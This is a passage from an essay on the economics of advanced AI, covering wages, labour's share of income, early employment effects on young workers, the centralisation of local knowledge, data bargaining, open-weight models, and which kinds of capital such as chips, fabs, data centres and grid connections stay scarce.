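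The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). His argument depends on compute being limited, so that using it for one thing means giving up another. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, adds that something similar has already happened to less skilled workers. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought them into competition with huge numbers of people who were better at every task. Their incomes still rose a great deal, because the more skilled had more valuable work to do than assembly-line jobs.

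Tabarrok also points out that machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60 per cent of income. Automation makes people richer, and they spend some of the extra money on things that take labour to produce. It encourages investment in equipment that makes workers more productive, such as computers for secretaries and engineers. It also creates new tasks. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that about six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

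This record is impressive, but in every case there was work that the machines could not do. A new task helps workers only if they can do it more cheaply than AI. Workers can have a comparative advantage even if AI can do every task, but that doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Suppose servers become so plentiful that an audit sells for 10p. The server still gives up 5 audits for each lesson plan, and Priya still gives up half an audit, so her comparative advantage has not changed. But she can now charge at most 50p for a lesson plan, so she earns at most £1 an hour. In his later writing, Tabarrok accepts that comparative advantage does not logically guarantee high wages.

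Whether £1 an hour is a disaster depends on what it buys. If AI has also made food and housing a hundred times cheaper, Priya is no worse off. The danger is that something she needs stays scarce while others can use it more profitably.

### Land and subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, sets out this danger with a standard formula for output. Suppose

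output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1.

Wages equal what one more worker adds to output. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by a thousand while factories, roads and other capital grow only a hundredfold, the wage falls to about a quarter of what it was. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage still falls by half, because the amount of land has not changed. Better technology would have to double productivity to make up the difference. Barnett thinks it could well do this and more for many years, since AI would speed up research. But technology cannot improve forever, and the supply of AI workers could keep growing until their pay only just covers the cost of running them.

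When all workers are human, starvation sets a floor under wages, because if workers starve, the workforce shrinks and pay rises again. With AI in the workforce, the floor is the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Land that could grow food might earn more with a data centre on it. Barnett guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, not the output of a model. They also cover only wages, and someone with dividends or a pension could still live very well.

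Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result by leaving land out of the analysis. A representative 1 per cent of workers could be moved to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. If a competitive economy doesn't move them, they must be adding at least as much where they are, so total wages cannot be lower than before AI, though some individuals can still lose. But if land is scarce, the zone has to outbid the AI economy for it, and the argument fails. Restrepo acknowledges this and replies that income from wages and land together would still rise. Workers who own no land could still be worse off.

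### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses in 1960 could pull as much as earlier horses, and they surely had a comparative advantage in some kind of work. But their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay and stabling, so farmers stopped breeding them.

In a follow-up post, Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. Engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, while people and AI have different strengths. People can use new technology and equipment to become more productive, which horses could not do. People also own the AI and will spend part of what they earn from it on one another's work.

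The first two reasons hold for AI so far, but they weaken as AI approaches the ability to do all paid work. By then, AI could also use the new equipment. Ownership is a more lasting difference between people and horses, though it protects people as owners rather than as workers. Someone with enough shares could live on the returns even if their labour lost its market value. But ownership is very uneven, and the owners may not want much that other people can supply. The comparison with horses is also more useful as a warning about wages than as a population forecast, because horses disappeared when their owners stopped breeding them, whereas people decide for themselves whether to have children.

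### Work that people want humans to do

Computers have long been better at chess than any person, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Imas expects jobs to move towards what he calls the "relational sector", where customers value the human being as part of the service. This sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and live performance.

Even a mild taste for such work could in principle keep labour's share high. The economist Philip Trammell shows this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

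10 × (1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work, but each extra unit adds less than the last. Now hold *L* at 1 and let *K* grow. At market prices, human work accounts for 12 per cent of spending when *K* is 2, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. By then machine-made goods are so cheap that people spend almost everything on concerts and the like.

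Trammell nevertheless thinks that labour's share will probably tend towards zero. The example works only if human labour is the only thing that stays scarce, and many other things could too, from minerals to natural beaches. Some people may never tire of what machines can give them, such as extra years of life. Armies and litigants may also keep buying more machine-made goods as long as their rivals do. Human services also take time to enjoy, so if AI provides a better way to spend an evening, people may turn down a concert even when it is free.

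New products are perhaps the largest threat to human work's share of spending. People spend money on cars and smartphones that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 would have left out of a forecast. That economist could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now because other drinks multiplied. Human work could lose share in the same way, even if no machine ever passes for a human performer.

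The example also gives little evidence of how strong the preference for human work will be. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Nursing and teaching are far bigger, but people may value a nurse mainly for competence, which AI could supply. Labour's share could also stay above zero without helping most workers much, for example if it settled below 5 per cent or went mostly to a few stars. We can't predict wages from any of this, and Trammell thinks they could rise even as labour's share disappears.

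### Young workers since 2022

AI has so far taken over only some of the work that people do, so current payrolls are a poor test of these long-run arguments, but they can show which workers have lost ground first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with or do.

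They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

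Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying more of them off. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares. An employer who can use AI instead of a new graduate can leave the post unfilled without cutting anyone's pay. Applicants, who have no job from which to bargain, are then the first to lose bargaining power.

Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users of Anthropic's Claude mostly handed over whole tasks. Where users mainly worked on tasks together with the AI, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson had drawn this contrast earlier in *The Turing Trap* (2022), arguing that AI that imitates people takes away their bargaining power, while AI that assists them lets them insist on a share of the gains. The same tool can do both,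 though, as when a program helps a senior engineer do the work of three juniors and so replaces them.

It is still unclear how much of the gap AI has caused. Excluding technology firms, or allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, makes little difference. But exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. The correction for graduates may go too far, since AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach.

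Timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, then fell back to roughly its earlier relative level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a simple return to normal cannot explain the later decline. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures every month, notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that AI probably did not drive the earlier part.

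The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The payroll and unemployment findings could both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a different one and never count as unemployed.

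The decline has continued since. In July 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower than a year before, the 34th monthly fall in a row by that measure, according to Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*. AI has probably contributed, in my reading of the evidence,

 though nobody can yet say by how much. Experienced workers may have escaped so far because much of what they know comes from practice, and nobody has written it down for AI to learn.

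## Knowledge, and what happens when AI can copy it

Unwritten knowledge is more common than it may seem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the examples of a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent whose knowledge consists almost entirely of short-lived opportunities. Hayek thought nearly everyone knows something useful about their own time and place that others do not. Others can benefit from it only by leaving the decision to that person or getting their active cooperation.

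Hayek was arguing against central planning. A planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. So the planner has to find a way to leave decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot". Local knowledge also gives the man on the spot bargaining power. The shipper's customers cannot seize what he knows, and anyone they hired instead would have to learn it first. His power is limited, because a second shipper who knows about the same steamers can undercut him.

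### A café manager and her headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled Hayek's argument and asked how AI would affect it. In their model, a café chain has a headquarters and two managers. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can work together only through headquarters.

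Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could earn if she fell out with headquarters. If she owns her café, learning about her customers raises this fallback income as well as the chain's earnings. If headquarters owns it, her fallback income is zero because she can't use what she has learned without the café.

Suppose that another week spent learning about her customers would let her and headquarters earn £60 more from her café. Without headquarters she could earn only £12 of that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this fraction, here 0.2, her local autonomy. In the six possible orders of arrival, she comes before headquarters in three, and straight after it, with the other manager still to come, in one. The week's effort therefore earns her

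£60 ÷ 6 + £12 ÷ 2 = £16 if she owns the café, and

£60 ÷ 6 = £10 if headquarters owns it.

(In the other two orders she arrives last, which gives her a third of whatever her effort adds to the whole chain, whoever owns the cafés.) She will work harder as an owner, because she keeps more of what her effort produces. Owning the ovens gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, since an oven is useless to it without someone who knows what to bake. So if the managers' knowledge cannot be separated from them, the chain as a whole does better when they own the cafés, which is the model's version of Hayek's conclusion.

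### When headquarters can learn what she knows

Now suppose that an AI can work out the neighbourhood's tastes from till records. The knowledge can then go wherever the café goes, and headquarters can own both and run them together, for example by moving stock between them. The gain from doing so is the coordination multiplier, the factor by which joint running raises the value of extra effort. If the multiplier is 2, the manager's week of learning is worth £120 when she works with headquarters, and her sixth of that is £20. This is more than the £16 she would get as an owner, so central ownership now gives her the stronger reason to work. If the multiplier is only 1.5, she gets £15 and ownership still motivates her more. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

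coordination multiplier > 1 + 3 × local autonomy,

which is 1.6 when autonomy is 0.2. If the manager could achieve half as much alone as with headquarters, the threshold would be 2.5. Central ownership can also win below the threshold, because headquarters has more reason to invest when it controls both cafés.

Headquarters also has to be able to use all this knowledge. By one estimate that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite, people can consciously reason through only about 60 bits of information a second, while AI models can take in hundreds of pages at once. If a chain has *N* similar cafés and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them, the condition becomes

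multiplier > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + local autonomy × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and autonomy of 0.2, the threshold is about 6 if headquarters can coordinate 20 of them, 1.5 if it can coordinate 80, and 1.2 if it can coordinate all of them. AI can therefore favour central ownership even where the knowledge was never secret but there was too much of it for headquarters to handle.

These results concern the size of the total, not who gets it. A manager without a café has lost her fallback, so headquarters can drive a harder bargain with her. In the model, she takes part in the original decision about ownership and could ask for compensation before agreeing. A real manager often has no such chance, because her employer owns the tills and the records already contain years of her decisions about what to order.

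### Evidence from shops and large firms

Some shop managers lost their discretion long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop stocked and how much.

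Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growth of large firms. The four biggest American retailers took less than 15 per cent of sales in the 1970s and now take more than 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

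The two retail cases are better evidence than the figures on concentration, because they show headquarters taking over decisions once it could see what the managers saw. Concentration has many other possible causes, such as mergers and cheap imports, and a large firm can still leave many decisions to its local managers. Almost all of these changes came before AI could learn much from workers' records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their theory and suggest testing it more directly by checking whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions to headquarters.

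### Why decisions may stay local

Some local knowledge will be hard to send to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention dexterity, reading people's faces, and rare situations with little data to learn from, though they expect people's advantage over AI in these areas to shrink. Distance can matter too, since a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Privacy laws may stop a firm from pooling its data, licensing rules may require a human pilot, and people may prefer a human judge.

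Only some of this helps people bargain. The rover makes its own decisions, but no worker gains from that. If each café had its own AI manager, decisions would be local, but the human manager would still be out of a job.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replied that the knowledge could flow the other way. In a café franchise, headquarters has the expertise in marketing and supply chains, while the local owner mostly follows a manual. With an AI that can forecast demand and manage stock, the owner might leave the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched teams without it, and points out that platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools that only large firms used to have.

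Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but they still expect the centre to have the stronger position where cafés gain a lot from acting together. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the size of the coordination multiplier in real industries, which nobody seems to have measured. Goldfarb's argument also requires many competing AI models, or open ones, because an owner who leaves the franchise but relies on a single AI supplier still depends on one company. Even with many suppliers, the owner's gain may be modest. If the café across the road has the same AI adviser, neither has an advantage, and customers get most of the benefit through lower prices.

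### Workers and owners of data

Copying affects workers, owners of data and AI laboratories differently. Workers can lose control of what they know by selling it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. For example, an AI company might offer tax advisers £5,000 each to explain how they spot false invoices. Refusing doesn't keep the knowledge secret if a colleague accepts, so it makes sense for each adviser to take the money, and soon the company needs none of them. The advisers undercut each other, as the owners of left gloves do.

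Workers can withdraw their labour by striking, but they cannot withdraw knowledge that an AI has already learned from them. If tax advisers strike, the AI can keep using everything they taught it and lacks only what they would have learned next. Their bargaining power therefore depends on how quickly the old knowledge goes out of date. Hayek stressed that economic problems arise because circumstances keep changing. The shipper in his example, who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, cannot rely on last year's list of them. But if ships report their free space automatically, an AI can keep up without asking him.

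Owners of data can often keep control of it more easily than workers can keep control of their knowledge. A hospital can keep its scans on its own computers and let a developer use them only under contract. How much bargaining power this gives the hospital depends on how many others have similar scans. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge it without seeing it, and once they have seen it they may no longer need to pay.

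### Checking AI's work

Catalini and colleagues expect the human skill of checking AI's work to become more valuable as AI improves. Doing a task with AI gets cheaper as computing improves, but checking the result takes human time, which doesn't get cheaper. They therefore expect income to shift towards people who can tell good work from work that only looks good, and towards firms willing to pay for the damage that faulty work causes.

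Like the restaurant cook, a checker faces a ceiling on what they can charge. Suppose an AI drafts contracts, and one in fifty contains a mistake that costs the firm £500. Skipping the check costs the firm £10 a contract on average, so that is the most it will pay for a perfect check. If the AI improves until only one contract in 500 has such a mistake, the ceiling falls to £1. Checkers could make up the difference if there were far more contracts, or if firms began to trust AI with contracts where a mistake costs much more. The ceiling is lower still when somebody else bears the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release unchecked work when the firms keep the profits and others suffer the harm, so checkers would lose work too.

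AI can increasingly do the checking as well. Software can check a mathematical proof without human judgement if a person or an AI writes it in a suitable formal language. For the theoretical paper *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 derived the proofs and wrote the verification code, and a second AI, from OpenAI, helped review the manuscript. The human author directed the work and took responsibility for it.

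Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems may share blind spots, so that using one to check another creates false confidence. Suppose an AI checker misses 10 errors in every 100, and a second, similar AI overlooks 8 of those 10. A person who misses 30 per cent of errors, but whose misses are unrelated to the first AI's, would overlook only about 3 of the 10. The person is therefore worth hiring despite being a much worse checker overall. This is a good argument for using different kinds of checkers, but another company's AI, trained on different data, might provide that variety for less than a person would.

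People will keep some advantage in judging whether a result is what they wanted. Hayek wrote that only individuals know how much their goals matter to them. A couple planning a wedding, for example, can reject a menu that any chef would admire. But people have this knowledge as customers and cannot easily make a living from it. It is easier to charge for taking responsibility for mistakes, but this mainly requires enough money to pay compensation, so it may favour insurers and large firms over skilled workers.

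Experts may also become scarce because nobody trains them. People learn to check work partly by doing routine versions of it when they are young, and Catalini and colleagues warn of a "Missing Junior Loop" if AI takes over that routine work. The fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is consistent with this. A shortage would raise the pay of existing experts, while those who might have become experts would lose the routine work they would have learned from. Checking could therefore give some professionals a strong position for some years, but it is unlikely to replace the bargaining power that most workers lose when AI learns to copy their knowledge.

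### Collective bargaining over data

Workers who lose their hold on knowledge by selling it individually could try selling it together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users of AI appoint trusted organisations to bargain for them with AI companies over pay and over how the companies may use the information. Without such organisations, competition pushes the price of anything that costs nothing to copy towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process the most information.

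Suppose a developer can build a valuable scan-reading model with records from any 800 of 1,000 radiologists. If 200 radiologists refuse, the developer can still build it, but if 201 refuse together, it can't. A data union can therefore have bargaining power without signing up everyone. It needs more than 201 members, though, because the developer could break a union of that size by tempting a single member with a very good offer. To break a union of 400, it would have to win over 200.

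Like the glove owners, the members could still face outside substitutes, since the developer might buy scans from another country or train on data generated by another AI. A union also cannot take back what developers have already copied, so its power depends on new information and on older records that have stayed private. A union would have the most power where facts change quickly or are expensive to collect, as with clinical trials, and the least over ordinary prose, because developers already have so much of it.

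Another problem for many workers is that their employer owns the records of their work. They would have to bargain over whether it may record them or train AI on the results, mainly by threatening to withhold labour. Hollywood's screenwriters did something similar in 2023. After a 148-day strike, they won limits on how studios could use AI in writing scripts, but the agreement left open whether studios could train AI on the scripts they already had. The writers could stop new films by refusing to write, but that threat depends on studios still needing writers.

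Vincent and colleagues think that one alternative, regulation, will struggle against the political influence of AI companies, and that another, open models, will not help people who lack the capital to profit from them. Both points are reasonable, but the first also counts against data unions, which would need governments to exempt them from competition law and probably to stop developers from taking the data without asking. Collective bargaining looks worth trying where information is fresh and hard to get elsewhere, but it can't give workers lasting power over knowledge that developers have already copied or can get another way.

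### Laboratories' secrets and open models

AI laboratories are in some ways the best placed to withhold what they know. A laboratory can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell only the model's answers, so customers use the knowledge without holding it. It can also keep its training methods secret. But other laboratories can build something similar, which limits its bargaining power.

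Developers' secret methods seem to matter less to the performance of the most capable models than the amount of compute used to train them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the top models' performance to training compute. That compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread across the industry made training about 7.5 times more efficient. Secret methods mattered more for small models, where some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to get the same performance.

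These estimates come from one general test of knowledge and reasoning, and they predate most of the models that learn to reason by long trial and error. They also count only the final training run, while laboratories spend much of their compute on experiments. The study may therefore understate what the leading laboratories know. Still, it suggests that a rival who stole a laboratory's research notes would struggle to match its best model without a similar amount of compute.

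Rivals can also learn from the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up by hiring their researchers, reconstructing their methods from public hints, or training its own model on their models' answers. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI judges that training on a leader's answers helps most, perhaps reducing the compute needed several-fold, but probably does not make up for a tenfold gap.

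As a result, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each one's lag by finding when a closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

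How much this weakens the laboratories depends on how much customers value having a model that is a few months newer. Suppose the best closed model is worth £1,000 a week to an architect, while an older open one is worth £900 and costs £60 to run. The open model leaves the architect £840 better off, so the closed laboratory can charge at most £160. For a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest AI, the closed model might also be worth £1,000 but the older one only £100, so the laboratory could charge up to £960. Open models therefore take away most of a laboratory's power over ordinary customers, but much less of its power over customers who need the newest model. Competition from other closed laboratories can lower the price in both cases.

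The lag could also grow. Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have better ones. If they kept their best models private, rivals could not train on those models' answers, and the laboratories could use the models to speed up their own research. Open competition also depends on companies continuing to give models away, and several have changed their minds about this, in both directions. A downloaded model also doesn't include everything needed to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

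Running a model also takes computing power. When Moonshot introduced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, it had to stop accepting new subscribers after three days because demand exceeded its capacity (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot then released the weights, so that anyone with enough chips could run the model themselves.

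## Capital, and which kinds stay scarce

Moonshot could give away its model, but not the chips that run it. Chips are capital, and Rudolf Laine, who writes about AI and society, argues that capital will matter more than ever once AI can do most of the work people are paid for. The argument has five steps:

1. AI lets capital replace labour in more and more kinds of work, because a data centre can do what an office full of people used to do.
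2. Until now, money has been surprisingly bad at buying the work of very talented people.
3. AI removes that difficulty, so money buys results more reliably.
4. People without money lose their main way of overtaking those who have it, which was to be better at something.
5. Whoever owns a lot of capital when such AI arrives therefore keeps the lead, perhaps for good.

The second step explains why the rich do not already win everything. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent about $70,000, most of it from the US Army, on a flying machine that crashed into the Potomac in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane they had paid for with the profits from their bicycle shop. To hire people like the Wrights, Langley would have had to think of doing so and recognise them, and they would have had to want the job.

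Once someone has found an AI that works as well as a brilliant engineer, nobody else has to repeat the search. Anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of it, even on dull work. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders. Laine doubts that governments would undo the inequality this would create, because large falls in inequality have mostly come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

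Cheap copies of talent also help people with little money. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can use AI to answer a landlord's legal team, which Laine agrees is an important benefit. But it may not last, because once both sides have excellent AI lawyers, the side that can pay for more computing may regain the advantage.

The last step is the weakest, because owners compete with one another, some spend their fortunes, and others invest badly. Owners also keep their property only while somebody protects it.

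### Why the kind of capital matters

Critics of Laine's argument reply that "capital" is too broad a category. Someone with a fleet of ice cream vans and someone with a rare-earth refinery both own capital, but only the refinery owner has much that an AI company needs. Laine answers, correctly, that chip factories and power stations are capital too. The objection doesn't show that people who own only their labour would be better off, but it does change which owners of capital we should expect to benefit.

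Suppose a robot costs £50,000 to build, lasts five years and earns its owner £30,000 a year after running costs. It brings in three times its cost over its life, so other people build robots too, and the price of a robot's work falls until each one earns a little over £10,000 a year. If robots can build more robots for £5,000 each, earnings fall to a little over £1,000 a year. The owner of a thousand robots may still be rich, but has little bargaining power, because customers can easily get robots elsewhere.

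The owner of the only deep harbour on a coast can keep earning rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep the harbour in use, because nobody can build another. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) presents a model in which robots earn an ordinary competitive return, while the owners of AI models collect a lasting rent like the harbour owner's.

### When an asset keeps earning rent

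An asset can be impossible to reproduce and still earn almost nothing. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when this happens in an economy with a machine-made good that keeps getting cheaper, a scarce good such as land, and everything else. In this model,

rent on the scarce good = *b* × (total resources − resources spent on the machine-made good),

where *b* measures how much people want the scarce good compared with everything else. Suppose *b* is 1, total resources are 100, and 40 of them go on machine-made goods. The rent is then 60. If automation lets people have all the machine-made goods they want for 10, they have more left to bid for land, and the rent rises to 90. But if low prices make them want so much more that they spend 50, the rent falls to 50. Cheap production therefore enriches landowners only if people end up spending less on what the machines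 make.

Song then looks at compute itself, under two technologies. In the first, the stock of chips is fixed, but producers can partly substitute other resources for chips, so an extra chip is worth only the other resources it saves. If customers want a fixed amount of output and the technology keeps improving, producers need less of those other resources over time, so an extra chip saves less and less. In a simulation, compute rent falls from 64.28 to about 0.000004, even though every chip is in use and nobody can make another.

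In the second technology, the number of chips limits output, and adding other resources cannot raise that limit. Customers want more than the limit allows, so an extra chip is worth whatever they would pay for the extra output. As other costs fall, customers can bid more and chip owners keep more of each payment. Compute rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. These figures come from invented economies, so only the direction of the change matters.

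The number of chips is limited in both cases, but chips are in short supply only when that limit holds back output that people would pay for. Better software could end the shortage by letting each chip do more, and new uses for AI could bring it back.

Factories that can make advanced chips are scarce for now. According to Counterpoint Research (2026), the revenue of companies that make chips to other firms' designs grew by 36 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and AI companies still wanted more advanced chips than the factories could supply. But high rents also fund new factories, so an owner's bargaining power depends on how long a competitor would take to build one.

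### When machines hold back growth

Until now, people's ability to think and make decisions has limited production. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can replace human thought in every essential task, physical capital, such as chips and robots, will limit production instead. Software can be copied to any machine that can run it, but the machines themselves have to be built.

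Their theory treats machines and thinking as complements, so that each is of little use without the other. One version of their formula is

output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ machines + ½ ÷ thinking).

With 100 units each of thinking and machines, output is 100, and half of the income goes to each. If AI raises the supply of thinking to 10,000 units while machines stay at 100, output rises only to 198, and the owners of machines receive 99 per cent of the income. The remaining 1 per cent pays for all the thinking, whether people or AI systems do it.

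If even a few essential tasks still need a person, human effort remains a limit and workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run. The share going to AI software shrinks towards zero whether or not such tasks remain.

The machines' share approaches 100 per cent only if the supply of thinking keeps growing faster than the supply of machines. But the paper assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case its formula would hold both shares steady. A more cautious conclusion is that owners of machines gain for as long as software spreads faster than anyone can build hardware. The gain goes to machine owners as a group, and a single owner whose robots are like everyone else's has no more bargaining power than before.

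Growiec and Wossnig disagree about software. Wossnig assumes that the owners of AI models collect about an eighth of all output, and perhaps much more later. Who is right depends largely on whether rivals and open models stay close behind the leaders.

### From chip tools to electricity

Some of the physical capital behind AI has only one supplier, and some has thousands.

**Chip tools.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print patterns on the most advanced chips (Asia Business Daily, *'Semiconductor Barometer' ASML Posts Strong Q3 Results*). ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production in 2019, so a new competitor would probably need many years. An analyst quoted in LaPedus (2026), *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, expects ASML to supply about 88 of its standard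 EUV machines in 2027. The largest buyer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, may get 38 of them but would like about 45. ASML or the Dutch government could withhold the machines, and the US government could stop production because ASML makes the light source in San Diego.

**Chip factories.** TSMC took 75 per cent of the revenue from making other firms' chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung took 6 per cent and China's SMIC 5 per cent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to take 44 per cent for the year under a wider definition of the industry that includes companies making chips for themselves.

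TSMC or the Taiwanese government could cause a chip shortage lasting years, because new factories are slow to build. TSMC itself announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The company may still be easier to replace than its market share suggests. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest process, called 2-nanometre, about half a year before TSMC was due to. But those were their own processors, and making a first product is much easier than making millions of chips for Nvidia. Samsung still has to reduce the number of faulty chips before it can win many such orders, according to Counterpoint Research. South Korea could cause a similar shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, since Korean firms make most of it.

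Data centres are concentrated in a few countries. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025, China had 14 per cent, and the European Union had less than 5 per cent (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *The Compute Coalition*, 2026). Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total.

Many companies can build a data centre, and they are spending heavily to do so. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the 2026 total at almost $1 trillion worldwide. The biggest American technology companies account for some $670 billion of that, which is about 2 per cent of US GDP. The five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026).

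A typical large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The owner can refuse to rent out the computers, and the host government can shut them down.

**Electricity and land.** Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and may use 950 by 2030, according to Candelon and colleagues. Many power stations can supply it, but connecting to the grid can take up to seven years in northern Virginia, five to seven in the United Kingdom and up to ten in the Netherlands, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Companies can avoid the queue by generating power on site, but large gas turbines also take two to three years or more to arrive, and one of the biggest manufacturers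 has sold out through 2028.

Land is plentiful, and its price hardly matters to a project that spends most of its money on computers. Land with a power connection is scarcer and can be worth much more, because a data centre can open there sooner. In a model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay costs $543 million, while doubling the price of its electricity costs $441 million. Someone with a site that can open a year earlier than the next-best one could therefore ask for up to about $540 million more. Grid operators, planning authorities and hostile neighbours can also delay a project, though in a large country the developer can often build elsewhere.

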